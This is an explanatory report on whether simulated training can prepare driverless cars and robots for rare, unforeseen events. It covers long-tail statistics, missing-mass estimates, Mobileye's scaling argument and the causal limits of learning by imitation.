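# Can simulated training prepare learning systems for rare, unforeseen real-world events?

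## What counts as a rare, unforeseen event, and how systems are trained for it

Driverless cars and a growing number of robots run on software built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The network turns camera images and other sensor readings into a decision about how to move. Instead of writing rules for these decisions, engineers train the network, which sets its values from recorded examples or from practice. The resulting system tends to work well in situations that resemble its training and less reliably in others. Simulation is one of the main ways engineers try to prepare systems for situations that occur too rarely on real roads. Most of the field evidence on how well this works comes from driverless cars, because many of their failures are reported in public filings.

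A police officer directing traffic is one example. In Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a crossing where the traffic lights were dark and an officer stood in the middle. Digital Trends' *Waymo's self-driving prototypes recognize hand signals* reports that the car stopped where it should, identified the officer, and then waited and moved as the officer signalled. Salon's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers* (2019) describes such signals as among the toughest situations for these cars. The situation is harder when the light works and shows red but the officer waves traffic through, because the car must then go through a red light, which it must otherwise never do.

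A single car may go for years without meeting a particular kind of rare event, but a large fleet will meet it much sooner. If the roads produced 10,000 kinds of odd event, each occurring once in 10 million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would wait an average of 1,000 years for any particular kind. But an odd event of some kind would occur every 1,000 miles on average. That is ten a year for the same driver, and 1,000 a week for a fleet that drives a million miles a week. Waymo (2026) reported that it drove more than 4 million miles a week in June, which on these invented numbers would mean more than 4,000 odd events a week, with each kind recurring at least every two and a half weeks on average.

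Real events differ in how rare they are, which the invented numbers leave out. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. An event that happens once in 10 million miles would have come up about 27 times, often enough for engineers to notice it. An event that happens once in a billion miles would probably not have come up at all, and nobody knows how many kinds of event are that rare.

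The *long tail* is the usual name for the many kinds of event that are each very rare but together happen often. On a graph of events against frequency, a few common events sit at one end and the rare ones form a long, thin tail. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that people in the field constantly discussed the "long-tail challenge" without a rigorous definition, and usually meant a seemingly endless supply of improbable, dangerous situations. The industry also uses "edge case" for a different idea, which The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) defines as an unscripted situation that no one trained the car to handle. In the same article, Matthew Raifman, who leads research on autonomous vehicles and policy at Berkeley, points out that some of these cases are edge cases for driverless cars but not for transportation.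 Tens of thousands of people leaving a festival is normal on a weekend in a big city, but it may be rare in the training data.

### Three degrees of foresight

So an event can be rare without being unforeseen. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) gives the example of the 1987 stock market crash, a long-tail event that a few people had identified as a hazard but that surprised nearly everyone else. Meeting an officer at a crossing is also rare for any one car, but Waymo anticipated it. Waymo (2024) listed responding to first responders' hand signals among the capabilities it had developed with emergency officials, and the testing company TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that the cars could recognise officers' instructions.

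Defining "seeing it coming" requires the notion of a *scenario*, a described type of situation from which a developer can produce many concrete variations. *A Survey on Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2022) breaks a driving scenario into three sets: the static surroundings (the crossing, the dark traffic light), the starting positions and properties of everything that moves, and what those things then do, such as the officer's gestures and the other drivers' reactions. It also describes a common division by level of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "officer directs traffic at a failed light". A logical scenario adds ranges: the officer stands between 5 and 30 metres away, at any hour of the day. A single functional scenario can yield millions of concrete scenarios, which fix every value and are the only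 kind that can run in a simulator.

An event on the road can then stand in three relations to what the developer prepared.

An event is *listed* if somebody wrote down its scenario and the system encountered versions of it in simulation or on a test track. The officer at the failed light is a listed event for Waymo.

A *new variation* is an event of a kind on the list, but with values outside the ranges anyone tried or in combination with something else. For example, the officer might wear a rain cape and signal with a torch while an ambulance approaches on the wrong side of the road. Officers and ambulances are both on the list, but their combination may not be.

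An *unlisted* event is of a kind that nobody wrote down. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) opens with a photograph from Japan in 2011 in which motorists make U-turns and drive away from a tsunami wave. Probably few developers had listed that kind of event.

An *unforeseen event*, in the strict sense, is an event of an unlisted kind, meaning a kind that nobody deliberately put into training or testing. It may still be in the data by accident, since a large body of recordings may well contain a flooded street or a loose horse that no engineer ever noticed. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) defines an "unknown scenario" more broadly, as anything that can happen and against which the vehicle has not been tested. That definition covers both the officer in the rain cape, who is a new variation of a listed kind, and the tsunami,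 which is an unlisted kind. The distinction is useful because developers can respond to new variations by producing more of them, but it is much less obvious how they should respond to an unlisted kind.

There are also far more possible new variations than listed kinds. A list of 10,000 kinds yields about 50 million pairs, even without changes in the weather. Marron and colleagues give reasons to think that no list will ever be complete: people invent new things, developers deploy systems in increasingly varied places and uses, and several events the designers overlooked may happen at the same time.

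Whether an event is a new variation of a listed kind or an unlisted kind is partly a matter of judgement. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that a "case" can mean a whole driving situation or a change in one patch of an image. An event can therefore fit a familiar description but produce images that are new to the system. Developers also do not publish their full lists, so an outsider who calls a particular failure "unforeseen" is usually guessing.

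*Coverage* is the share of real-world situations, weighted by how often they occur, that training or testing includes. Because of the weighting, coverage can be high even when many rare kinds of event are missing. If the developer lists 9,000 of the 10,000 kinds in the earlier example, and each mile counts as one situation, the missing 1,000 kinds together come up once in 10,000 miles, so coverage is 99.99 per cent. A fleet that drives a million miles a week still meets a hundred events a week from outside the list. These need not all cause crashes because, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* also observes, not every rare case is difficult, even if it never appeared during development. For example, a system that has never seen a particular make of lorry can still recognise it as a lorry. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) nonetheless concludes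 that developers cannot ignore the possibility that rare events will still pose substantial risk after deployment.

### When the event was foreseen and the car still fails

Listing an event in advance does not guarantee that a system will handle it well. In July 2026 NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to developers about driverless cars that had entered active emergency scenes or had failed to recognise and respond to flares, flashing lights and traffic cones, all of which are foreseeable. It added that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

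Even if developers fully foresee the case of the officer at the red light, the car can still fail in several ways. Its perception software may not recognize the person as an officer, or may recognize the officer but misclassify the gesture. Or the software may get both right, but the car may stay still because the part of the system that plans its movements gives the red light priority. Training on more pictures of officers would help the car recognize them, but it wouldn't change the priority given to the red light.

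The last fault is also awkward because someone has to say what the right response is. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) discusses a hypothetical car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming from behind, and raises the question of whether that was "correct". The paper replaces verifying correctness with a continuous safety score for each simulated situation, and estimates how often the score would fall below a threshold in normal traffic. This is sensible for testing, but a system in training still needs a signal that distinguishes good responses from bad ones, and nobody has checked that the signal is right for a situation that nobody has thought about.

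Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told reporters for an article in The Star that when cars meet events outside their training, they often do not recognise that they are in trouble and so do not request help. The industry's standard fallback is remote human operators, but they cannot help a car that relies on its own software to call them if the software never does.

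### Training from records, in a simulator and in the world

Training usually starts with recordings of what a car's sensors picked up and what its driver did. In *behaviour cloning*, the training procedure feeds the network the sensor readings from one moment, compares the network's steering and speed outputs with what the driver did, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this over millions of moments. Because the actions in the data are the driver's and not the network's, this is a form of *learning from observation*. Behaviour cloning is weak on rare events because the logs contain few of them. Liu and Feng use the term "curse of rarity" for the condition in which most of the available data carries little information about the events that matter.

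In a simulator, the system learns by acting, which is called *learning from interaction*. The network outputs a command, the simulator computes what happens next, and a score rewards progress and penalizes collisions. The training procedure, called reinforcement learning, then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Simulated crashes hurt no one. The officer can appear a hundred thousand times overnight with a different gesture each time, but only if a person or a program has put an officer into the simulator.

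Robots in a laboratory can practise on real objects in the same way. A car cannot acceptably learn by trial and error among pedestrians, so real-world training for cars is mostly slower. Engineers collect what went wrong as the fleet drives and add it to the data, the list and the next round of training. Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, says the company's edge cases inform "ongoing improvements" of this kind and that their rate is falling as the company expands. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires feedback from the field. The drawback is that this feedback comes only after someone has been exposed to the first event. Marron and colleagues stress that, for reasons of safety, cost or ethics, one often wants the system to handle a new case correctly on first encounter.

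Developers can combine these methods, for instance by cloning from logs, practising in simulation and then testing on the road.

### Where a simulator gets its content

Simulators differ in what they contain and, more to the point, in where the contents come from.

A replay simulator starts from a recorded drive. Ding and colleagues report that most driverless-car companies keep libraries of scenarios they consider important, along with tools that convert driving logs into virtual scenes. The advantage of these scenes is that everything in them really happened, but dangerous ones are as rare in the recordings as they were on the road. Developers alter the recorded material to produce many new variations. Baidu randomly placed computer models of vehicles and pedestrians into its recordings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and Waymo randomly varied important parameters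 when reconstructing fatal crashes.

In a hand-built physics simulator, engineers program the roads, the shapes of objects, the equations of motion, the sensors and the rules for how other road users behave. They can include things that no car has ever recorded, and search programs can then look for combinations of settings that make the system fail. But the search covers only the settings that someone provided, so the simulator can include a tsunami only if an engineer thinks of one and programs how the water behaves.

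Learned *world models* are the newest of these tools. A world model, such as the Waymo World Model, is a neural network that predicts what comes next from the present scene and an action. When run repeatedly, it serves as a simulator. Its content comes from its training recordings and the network's recombinations of them. Before the current generation of such models, Ding and colleagues noted that a model that learns the distribution of recorded scenarios can generate unseen ones. But "unseen" can mean a recorded crossing with the officer moved two metres to the left, or a kind of event that no recording contains. A world model can also depict an event convincingly but get its consequences wrong, and where no recording exists there is little to check it against.

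### Open loop, closed loop and the gap to the real world

Simulators also differ in whether the system's actions affect what happens next. In an *open-loop* test, the system receives a recorded drive and issues a command at each moment, but its commands don't change the recording. The test measures how often the commands match the driver's. In *closed-loop simulation*, each command moves the simulated car, and the system bases its next decision on the view from the new position.

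If the car hesitates when the officer waves it on, the open loop counts one mismatch with the record, and at the next moment the recorded car is still halfway across the junction. In a closed loop, the car is still waiting, and the system has to deal with whatever its hesitation causes. The driver behind may pull out to overtake, or the officer may turn to the cross traffic.

How much of this a closed loop captures depends on how the other road users are controlled. Ding and colleagues distinguish between giving them a fixed trajectory and giving them a policy, a rule that chooses their movements as the scene unfolds. Fixed trajectories are easier to control but less flexible. A replay simulator that lets the tested car move but keeps everyone else on recorded tracks closes only half the loop, because the driver behind can't react to the hesitating car and will run into it.

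Even a fully closed-loop simulation differs from real driving. The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation is used in the real world. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts in the simulator and in 70 of 100 in physical tests, the gap is 25 percentage points. The gap can come from sensors, from physics such as tyre grip on wet leaves, or from people, who do not behave like programmed pedestrians. Real lidar returns, for example, are messier than computed ones, and Uber trained a neural network to imitate the real ones. Ding and colleagues judged that most scenario-generation methods of their time could not make scenarios both realistic and dangerous.

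The gap between simulation and reality is separate from coverage. A simulator can render ordinary traffic perfectly but include no officer, and more realism won't fix that omission. It can also include an officer who moves unrealistically, which adding more events to the simulation won't fix. The gap is hardest to measure for rare events because measuring it requires real attempts at the same event, which the developer lacks.

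Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, says the company aims to handle edge cases "regardless if we've seen them before". Suppose a system has learned from recorded data and in simulators, and performs well on the events on its developer's list. How much does that improve how it handles new variations of those events, and kinds of event on no list, when it first meets them in the physical world? How much does this depend on whether the system learned by watching or by acting, and on how the simulator differs from the world?

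## Statistical theory: how much data rare events demand

A developer with unlimited time could do without simulation. It would drive until every kind of rare event had occurred, train the system on all of them, and then drive further to check that the system could handle them. Statisticians can estimate how much data each step requires, and these estimates show where a simulator could help.

### Showing that failures are rare

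Checking comes last in practice, but all the other steps use the same arithmetic. Suppose a car fails with probability p on each mile, independently of other miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A developer whose car has done so can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would have given such a run less than a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At that confidence level, thirty million miles without a failure show at most that failures come less than once in ten million miles.

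Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to traffic deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Taking this rate as p, 3/p is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles are enough.

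The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes no deaths. If a fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference. If the rate were only 5 per cent lower, it would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale.

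*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, objects that RAND's model and two similar ones rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it hardly matters for the 11 billion, because the fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. A more serious problem is that the formula treats every mile as a trial of the same car on the same roads. A company that updates its software every few weeks never drives 275 million miles with one version. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, also thinks it unrealistic to judge a car by its mileage alone. He would rather ask how much the driving adds to the confidence already justified by careful design.

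The rule works for kinds of event as well as for failures. If a fleet has driven 270 million miles without encountering a particular kind of event, that kind probably occurs less than once in 90 million miles. This is much less reassuring when there are many such kinds. Suppose there were 10,000 kinds, each occurring on average once in 90 million miles. The fleet would have missed about 5 per cent of them, or 500 kinds, and one of those 500 would occur every 180,000 miles on average.

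### Testing whether the list is complete

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), based mainly at the Technical University of Munich, looked for a rule for when developers can stop collecting driving data. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many football stickers someone must buy to own every player at least once. They assume that a developer has sorted its recorded driving into scenario types, such as "lane change" and "cut-in", and counted each one. They then add one hypothetical type that the developer has missed, give it an assumed frequency, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. If the developer already has more samples than 95 per cent of the simulations needed, and hasn't found another type, then a missing type with that frequency probably doesn't exist.

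In most of their experiments, the number of samples needed follows the rule of three. Ruling out a missing type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios takes about 3,000 samples, one in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and one in 100,000 takes between 299,000 and 334,000. It makes almost no difference whether the list already has 15 types or 45, unless some of them are as rare as the hypothetical one. In their worked example, a developer with 50,000 samples can be 99 per cent confident that it has missed no type as common as one in 10,000. It would need about 513,000 samples to be as confident about types as common as one in 100,000.

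So driving data can be expected to cover every type of driving only down to a frequency that someone chooses beforehand, and Hauer and colleagues admit that choosing it is difficult. Three of their four distributions are invented, and the other has just six types, defined by hand. The method also needs independent samples from the right places, since more recording in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. The test considers only one missing type at a time, yet a thousand missing types, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, would add up to one per cent of all driving.

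### How much lies outside the list

*Missing mass* is the probability that the next event is of a kind not yet seen. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated it by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a developer has 1,000 incidents on file and 120 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimated chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12 per cent.

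This works because the next incident is in much the same position as each incident already in the file when compared with the other 999. For 120 of the incidents, the other 999 include none of the same kind, so the next incident has about a 12 per cent chance of being a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts the incidents. If an officer in a rain cape counts as a separate kind from an officer without one, there will be more one-offs and a larger missing mass.

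How quickly the missing mass shrinks depends on how sharply frequencies drop from common kinds of event to rare ones. If there were 10,000 equally common kinds, each occurring once in 10 million miles, a fleet would have missed about 37 per cent of them after 10 million miles and under 1 per cent after 50 million. Real frequencies are unlikely to be equal, and are often assumed to follow a power law, in which the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to i^(−b). A smaller b means a heavier tail, with more of the total frequency in very rare kinds.

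After N observations, the developer has probably seen the kinds whose frequency is well above 1/N and missed those well below it. The boundary lies at a rank of about N^(1/b). The frequencies beyond rank i add up to roughly i^(1−b), so the missing mass shrinks as N^(−(b−1)/b). With b = 1.25 this is N^(−0.2), and halving the missing mass takes 32 (2^5) times as much data. The developer with 1,000 incidents and a 12 per cent chance that the next is a new kind would need 32,000 incidents to reduce that chance to 6 per cent and about a million to reduce it to 3 per cent.

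In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) showed why road testing and fixing each failure works poorly when surprises have a heavy tail. He compared two cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and the developer drives a billion test miles, which yields about 1,000 surprises. In the first case there are only 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Each comes up about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second case there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The test reveals about 1 per cent of them, the engineers fix those, and 99,000 remain. The average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

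Koopman proposed that the roads look like the second case but had not measured it, so he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A developer could learn a good deal by counting how often surprises repeat. Almost none of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of its kind in the first case, but about 990 would be in the second, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass would then be 99 per cent. Developers have the incident files needed for this count, but outsiders mostly do not.

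The missing mass does not have to reach zero. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman writes that the relevant question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if they can do it at all.

### Learning from the rare events already in the data

After an event is recorded, the network still has to learn from it. Each training step adjusts the network's values by the gradient, which is the average of the changes computed from each example in a batch. If one example in a million shows a critical event, about one in every thousand batches of 1,000 examples will include one.

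Ordinary examples dilute the critical ones and also add noise that can hide their effect. Suppose one example in a million is critical and pushes some value in the network up by one unit, while each ordinary example pushes it up or down by one unit at random. After n examples, the critical ones have pushed the value up by n/1,000,000. The ordinary ones cancel on average but leave a random drift of about √n. The first critical example arrives after about a million examples, but the critical push doesn't match the drift until n reaches a trillion.

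This is the mechanism behind the "curse of rarity". In the 2024 Nature Communications version of their paper, Liu and Feng compare estimating the gradient from all the data with counting only the critical examples and setting the rest to zero. Both estimates are right on average if the contributions of ordinary examples average to zero. If individual contributions are also about as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones, using all the data gives at least 1/p times the variance, where p is the share of critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential because they measure rarity in powers of ten, and each extra factor of ten in rarity multiplies the variance by ten.

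They point out that methods for correcting unbalanced training data usually handle ratios below 1,000 to one, while the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer critical events to learn from. In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng argue that the training set of critical events must include near misses, where the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes, because the gradient has to reflect both rewarded and penalized behavior.

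The assumption about equal sizes is the weaker part of the theorem. Liu and Feng defend it mainly for the start of training, when the network's values are random. Later, a network that handles ordinary traffic well makes only small errors on it and needs only small changes, so a critical example that it gets wrong should stand out. The curse should therefore fade as training continues, unless ordinary driving stays noisy however good the network becomes.

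### Mobileye's scaling result

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argue that training does stay noisy. A driver might reasonably change lanes or stay put, but the recording shows only one choice. A network that has correctly learned that both are acceptable will still be counted wrong half the time, and each supposed error shifts its weights. From this, they conclude that if event frequencies follow a power law with exponent b, error falls with the amount of data, N, only as N^(−(b−1)/2b).

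The proof is in a companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), which describes a small network trained on synthetic examples. Nine in ten examples are of a common type with two equally correct answers, and a coin toss decides which one is recorded. The rest come from a long list of rare cases, each with one fixed correct answer, whose frequencies follow the power law. Over T training steps, a rare case with frequency p builds up a signal proportional to pT, while the coin tosses build up noise proportional to √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal exceeds the noise once T passes about 1/(d·p²).

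Encountering a case of frequency p takes about 1/p steps, so learning it takes about 1/p² steps, ignoring the factor d. This is why the exponent is exactly half the exponent for missing mass.

| Tail exponent b | Data needed to halve the missing mass | Data needed to halve the error in Mobileye's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |
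| 1.1 | 2,048 times | about 4.2 million times |

With b = 1.25, the error exponent is 0.1. To reduce the error from one in 100 to one in a million, a factor of 10^4, a developer would need (10^4)^10, or 10^40, times as much data, which is more than any fleet will ever collect.

The algebra is correct, but the 10^40 figure depends on several choices. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua chose b = 1.25 without measuring it on roads. They chose it because it gives an exponent of 0.1, which they say is close to those found for large language models. As the table shows, modest changes in b change the answer enormously.

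They also call the slow rate an information-theoretic limit, which is too strong. A program that stored every example would answer a rare case in their model correctly after seeing it once, so its error would shrink with the missing mass. The same improvement would then take 10^20 times the data, which is still impossibly large but shows that the other factor of 10^20 comes from the training method. Real networks can store single examples to some extent. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the observation that the best image-recognition methods fit their training sets almost perfectly and can fit even random labels.

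The post's proof also has a gap, because it estimates signal and noise without following the network through training. In the solution that the appendix constructs, the units that store the rare cases are switched off for every common example, so common examples don't change them. The noise would therefore stop reaching those units as training approached that solution. The proof makes a slow start plausible but doesn't establish the rate for the rest of training.

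Shalev-Shwartz, Mobileye's chief technology officer, and Shashua, its co-founder, have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* presents their posts as the scientific background to two products unveiled alongside them. They have also held this view since at least 2016, when they argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that one network trained from sensors to steering can need exponentially more examples than a system built from separate parts. This history is a reason to examine the choice of b closely, though it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

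Liu and Feng maintain that rarity itself is the problem and that the shape of the tail is not essential. This seems right for an event already in the data, because what matters then is the event's own frequency. But the shape of the tail is almost all that matters for events not in the data, as the difference between Koopman's two cases shows.

### When rare events resemble one another

Most of these calculations treat each kind of event as unrelated to the others. In Koopman's second case, fixing one surprise does nothing for the other 99,999. In Mobileye's proof, the right answers to the rare cases can be set by independent coin tosses, so learning one doesn't help predict another. In reality, learning to handle one kind of event can help with others. A ladder, a mattress and a sofa on the motorway are different kinds of object, but a car that brakes for anything large and solid in its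 lane handles all three, even if it has never seen one of them before.

Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and one fix works for a whole family. Each family then produces a surprise every 100 million miles and appears about ten times in the billion test miles, so the second case becomes the same as the first. How well fixes carry over to related events therefore matters at least as much as the number of kinds.

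The same point applies to missing mass, which measures novelty, not danger. The chance that the next event is both new and mishandled is the missing mass multiplied by the chance of failing on a new kind of event. If the missing mass is 12 per cent and the failure rate on new kinds is 5 per cent, that chance is 0.6 per cent. Halving the failure rate on new kinds reduces it as much as collecting 32 times as much data, if b is 1.25. Liu and Feng list better generalisation as one of three possible solutions, and note that people typically learn to drive in less than a hundred hours.

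Some evidence suggests that rare and ordinary driving behaviour follow the same statistical pattern. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one formula with one or two adjustable numbers describes both everyday behaviour and rare, dangerous deviations from it, in recordings of human drivers and automated cars. The fit is close, with an average R² of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. If this holds up, engineers could use data on normal driving to estimate how often drivers do something extreme. But the formula only describes deviations in quantities that someone already measures. It helps with new variations of known kinds of event, such as an unusually late swerve. It does not help with an event like a tsunami, which isn't an extreme value of anything recorded in ordinary traffic.

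Similar scenes can also mislead a system. Koopman gives the example of a stop sign on a pole with a person's hand on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian, and the car should stop, let them cross and drive on. If the pole is loose, the person is probably a road worker, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set contains all these elements, but the two nearly identical scenes require different responses, so a system that generalises from one to the other will fail. Koopman adds that retraining on a known edge case does not always work, so his 2018 assumption that engineers can fix whatever they find may be too optimistic.

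### What a simulator changes in these sums

A simulator lets a developer choose p. If an event makes up one in a million real examples and the developer raises it to one in a hundred training examples, the variance penalty in Liu and Feng's theorem falls from a million to a hundred. In Mobileye's model, the amount of data required grows with 1/p², so the same change reduces it by a factor of 100 million. These gains are large, and most of the doubts about the proofs don't affect them, because any training method learns more easily from frequent events. But the frequencies are now artificial, so to estimate how often the car would fail on real roads, the developer has to weight the results back to the real frequencies, as in importance sampling.

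Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to train against the worst-performing scenario instead of the average one, with many generated variations of each, so that a rare scenario counts as much as a common one. This can prepare a system only for scenarios that their tool, Meteor, can find and name. They claim that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools, while Koopman thinks that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem can't settle this because it assumes a finite list of rare cases.

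In Koopman's second case, engineers could simulate each of the 1,000 or so kinds they had found a million times and eliminate every failure on them, and the car would still meet an unsafe surprise every 1.01 million miles. More simulated miles don't help, because the simulator draws from the engineers' list and the remaining surprises aren't on it. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a related problem in testing, which software engineers call the pesticide paradox. Debugging a system until it passes a set of tests removes only the bugs that those tests can find. Likewise, a billion simulated miles without a death would put a 95 per cent limit on the death rate in the simulator, but that limit would apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulator includes what happens there.

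Additions to the list have to come from people's imagination, from recordings, or from the road. Simulation could still reduce the harm from unlisted events if practice on listed kinds makes the system less likely to fail on unlisted ones. With b = 1.25, even halving the chance of failure would reduce that harm as much as driving 32 times as far. Counting events cannot establish whether practice has this effect, because it depends on whether the system has learned what makes a situation dangerous or only what dangerous situations in its training looked like.

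## Causal and learning theory: what can be learned by watching and what requires acting

Recordings of traffic don't always show what makes a situation dangerous, because that is a question about cause and effect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings of cars approaching a crossing where a person stands at the kerb. In 200 of them the driver slowed down, and the person then stepped out in 180 (90 per cent). In the other 800 the driver kept the same speed, and the person stepped out in 40 (5 per cent).

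Slowing may cause people to cross because they take it as an invitation. Alternatively, drivers may slow because they notice a glance or a shift of weight, not captured in the recording, and realise that the person is about to cross. In that case the person steps out whatever the car does, which happens in 220 of every 1,000 approaches. Both explanations can produce identical recordings, but they lead to different results once a car chooses its own speed.

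| People who step out | If slowing invites them | If drivers slow because they foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| In recordings where the driver kept speed | 5% | 5% |
| When the learner always keeps speed | 5% | 22% |
| When the learner always slows | 90% | 22% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this distinction between seeing and doing central to the study of causes. In his notation, P(steps out | keeps speed) is the share among recorded cars that kept their speed, and P(steps out | do(keeps speed)) is the share when something forces the car to keep its speed. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, compare their results with the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observational probabilities, even when known perfectly, almost never settle every question about interventions. With a million recordings, the developer could estimate the 5 per cent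 more precisely but still wouldn't know whether the car faces a 5 per cent chance or a 22 per cent chance.

Acting can show which explanation is right. If the car slowed on 20 approaches, about 18 people would step out under the first explanation and four or five under the second. Slowing is luckily also the safe action, since a test that required the car to keep its speed would endanger pedestrians.

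### How a watcher can still find the cause

An observer can sometimes use prior knowledge to rule out an explanation. For example, if a parked van hid each person from the driver until the last moment, the drivers can't have been reacting to the person shifting their weight. People bring a lot of this knowledge to driving, and a network may learn some of it from other data. Richens and Everitt also note that causal direction can be identified from observations alone if the process that produced them satisfies certain extra assumptions, though someone has to know that the assumptions hold.

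Recordings can also contain experiments that somebody else ran. Suppose the council builds a speed hump before the crossing, so that every driver slows. If slowing invites people to cross, the share who step out rises from 22 to 90 per cent. If it doesn't, the share stays at 22. The developer can learn which is true from the recordings alone. Drivers often create smaller experiments like this when they slow for a pothole or a phone call, and a large fleet records many of them. The developer does need to know that the reason for slowing had nothing to do with the pedestrian.

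This makes watching a much stronger method than the 1,000 recordings suggest, at least for common situations, but it helps less with rare ones. If a fleet has five recordings of drivers encountering floodwater, and all five drivers braked, the recordings can't be used to compare braking with any other response.

### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A related problem arises when a network copies someone who knew more than it does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

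The model then has to choose a box without the expert's information. It picks one at random and assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, because every recorded choice of that box led to a prize. The true probability is 1/2. The expert's choice was evidence about where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Treating the model's own actions as interventions, in Pearl's sense, corrects the error, because choosing a box then leaves the model's probabilities for the prize's location unchanged.

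But knowing when this fix is right requires knowing the causal structure. If opening a box put the prize into it, the recordings would look the same and the model's certainty would be justified.

The error can persist over many steps. Ortega and colleagues built a model of an expert playing five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chose the best machine 60 per cent of the time. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one of three 20-round runs and mostly repeated wrong choices in the other two. When it treated those choices as interventions, it was playing mainly the best machine by the end of all three runs. These runs illustrate the mechanism, but three are too few to show reliably how often it occurs.

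In a car, the equivalent might be a driver who pulls out of a blind junction because a passenger has said the road is clear. A network that copies the manoeuvre, and takes its own recent movements as an input, could treat having started to pull out as a sign that nothing is coming. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence of actions and observations, because none of them would include what the expert knew.

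The effect shrinks when the learner's observations reveal what the expert knew. A driverless car with cameras and lidar on all sides often has more information than a human driver, so the effect may be negligible in ordinary traffic. It is more worrying in unusual scenes, where a human driver may rely on a shout or a radio warning.

### How small errors add up

Even with nothing hidden, a copying system's own mistakes change what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that errors in behaviour cloning can compound for this reason. Suppose a cloned network makes the wrong choice in one of every 10,000 steps in situations its expert visited. A drive of 1,000 steps, which lasts under two minutes at ten decisions a second, then has about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one mistake.

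The mistake might move the car half a metre towards the kerb. If no recording shows a car in that position, the network has no example to copy and may make another mistake that takes it further from the recordings. In the worst case, every remaining step goes wrong. A 10 per cent chance of losing up to 1,000 steps gives an expected loss of up to 100. In general, for an error rate ε and T steps, the expected extra loss is at most T²ε, and in some artificial problems it does grow with the square of T.

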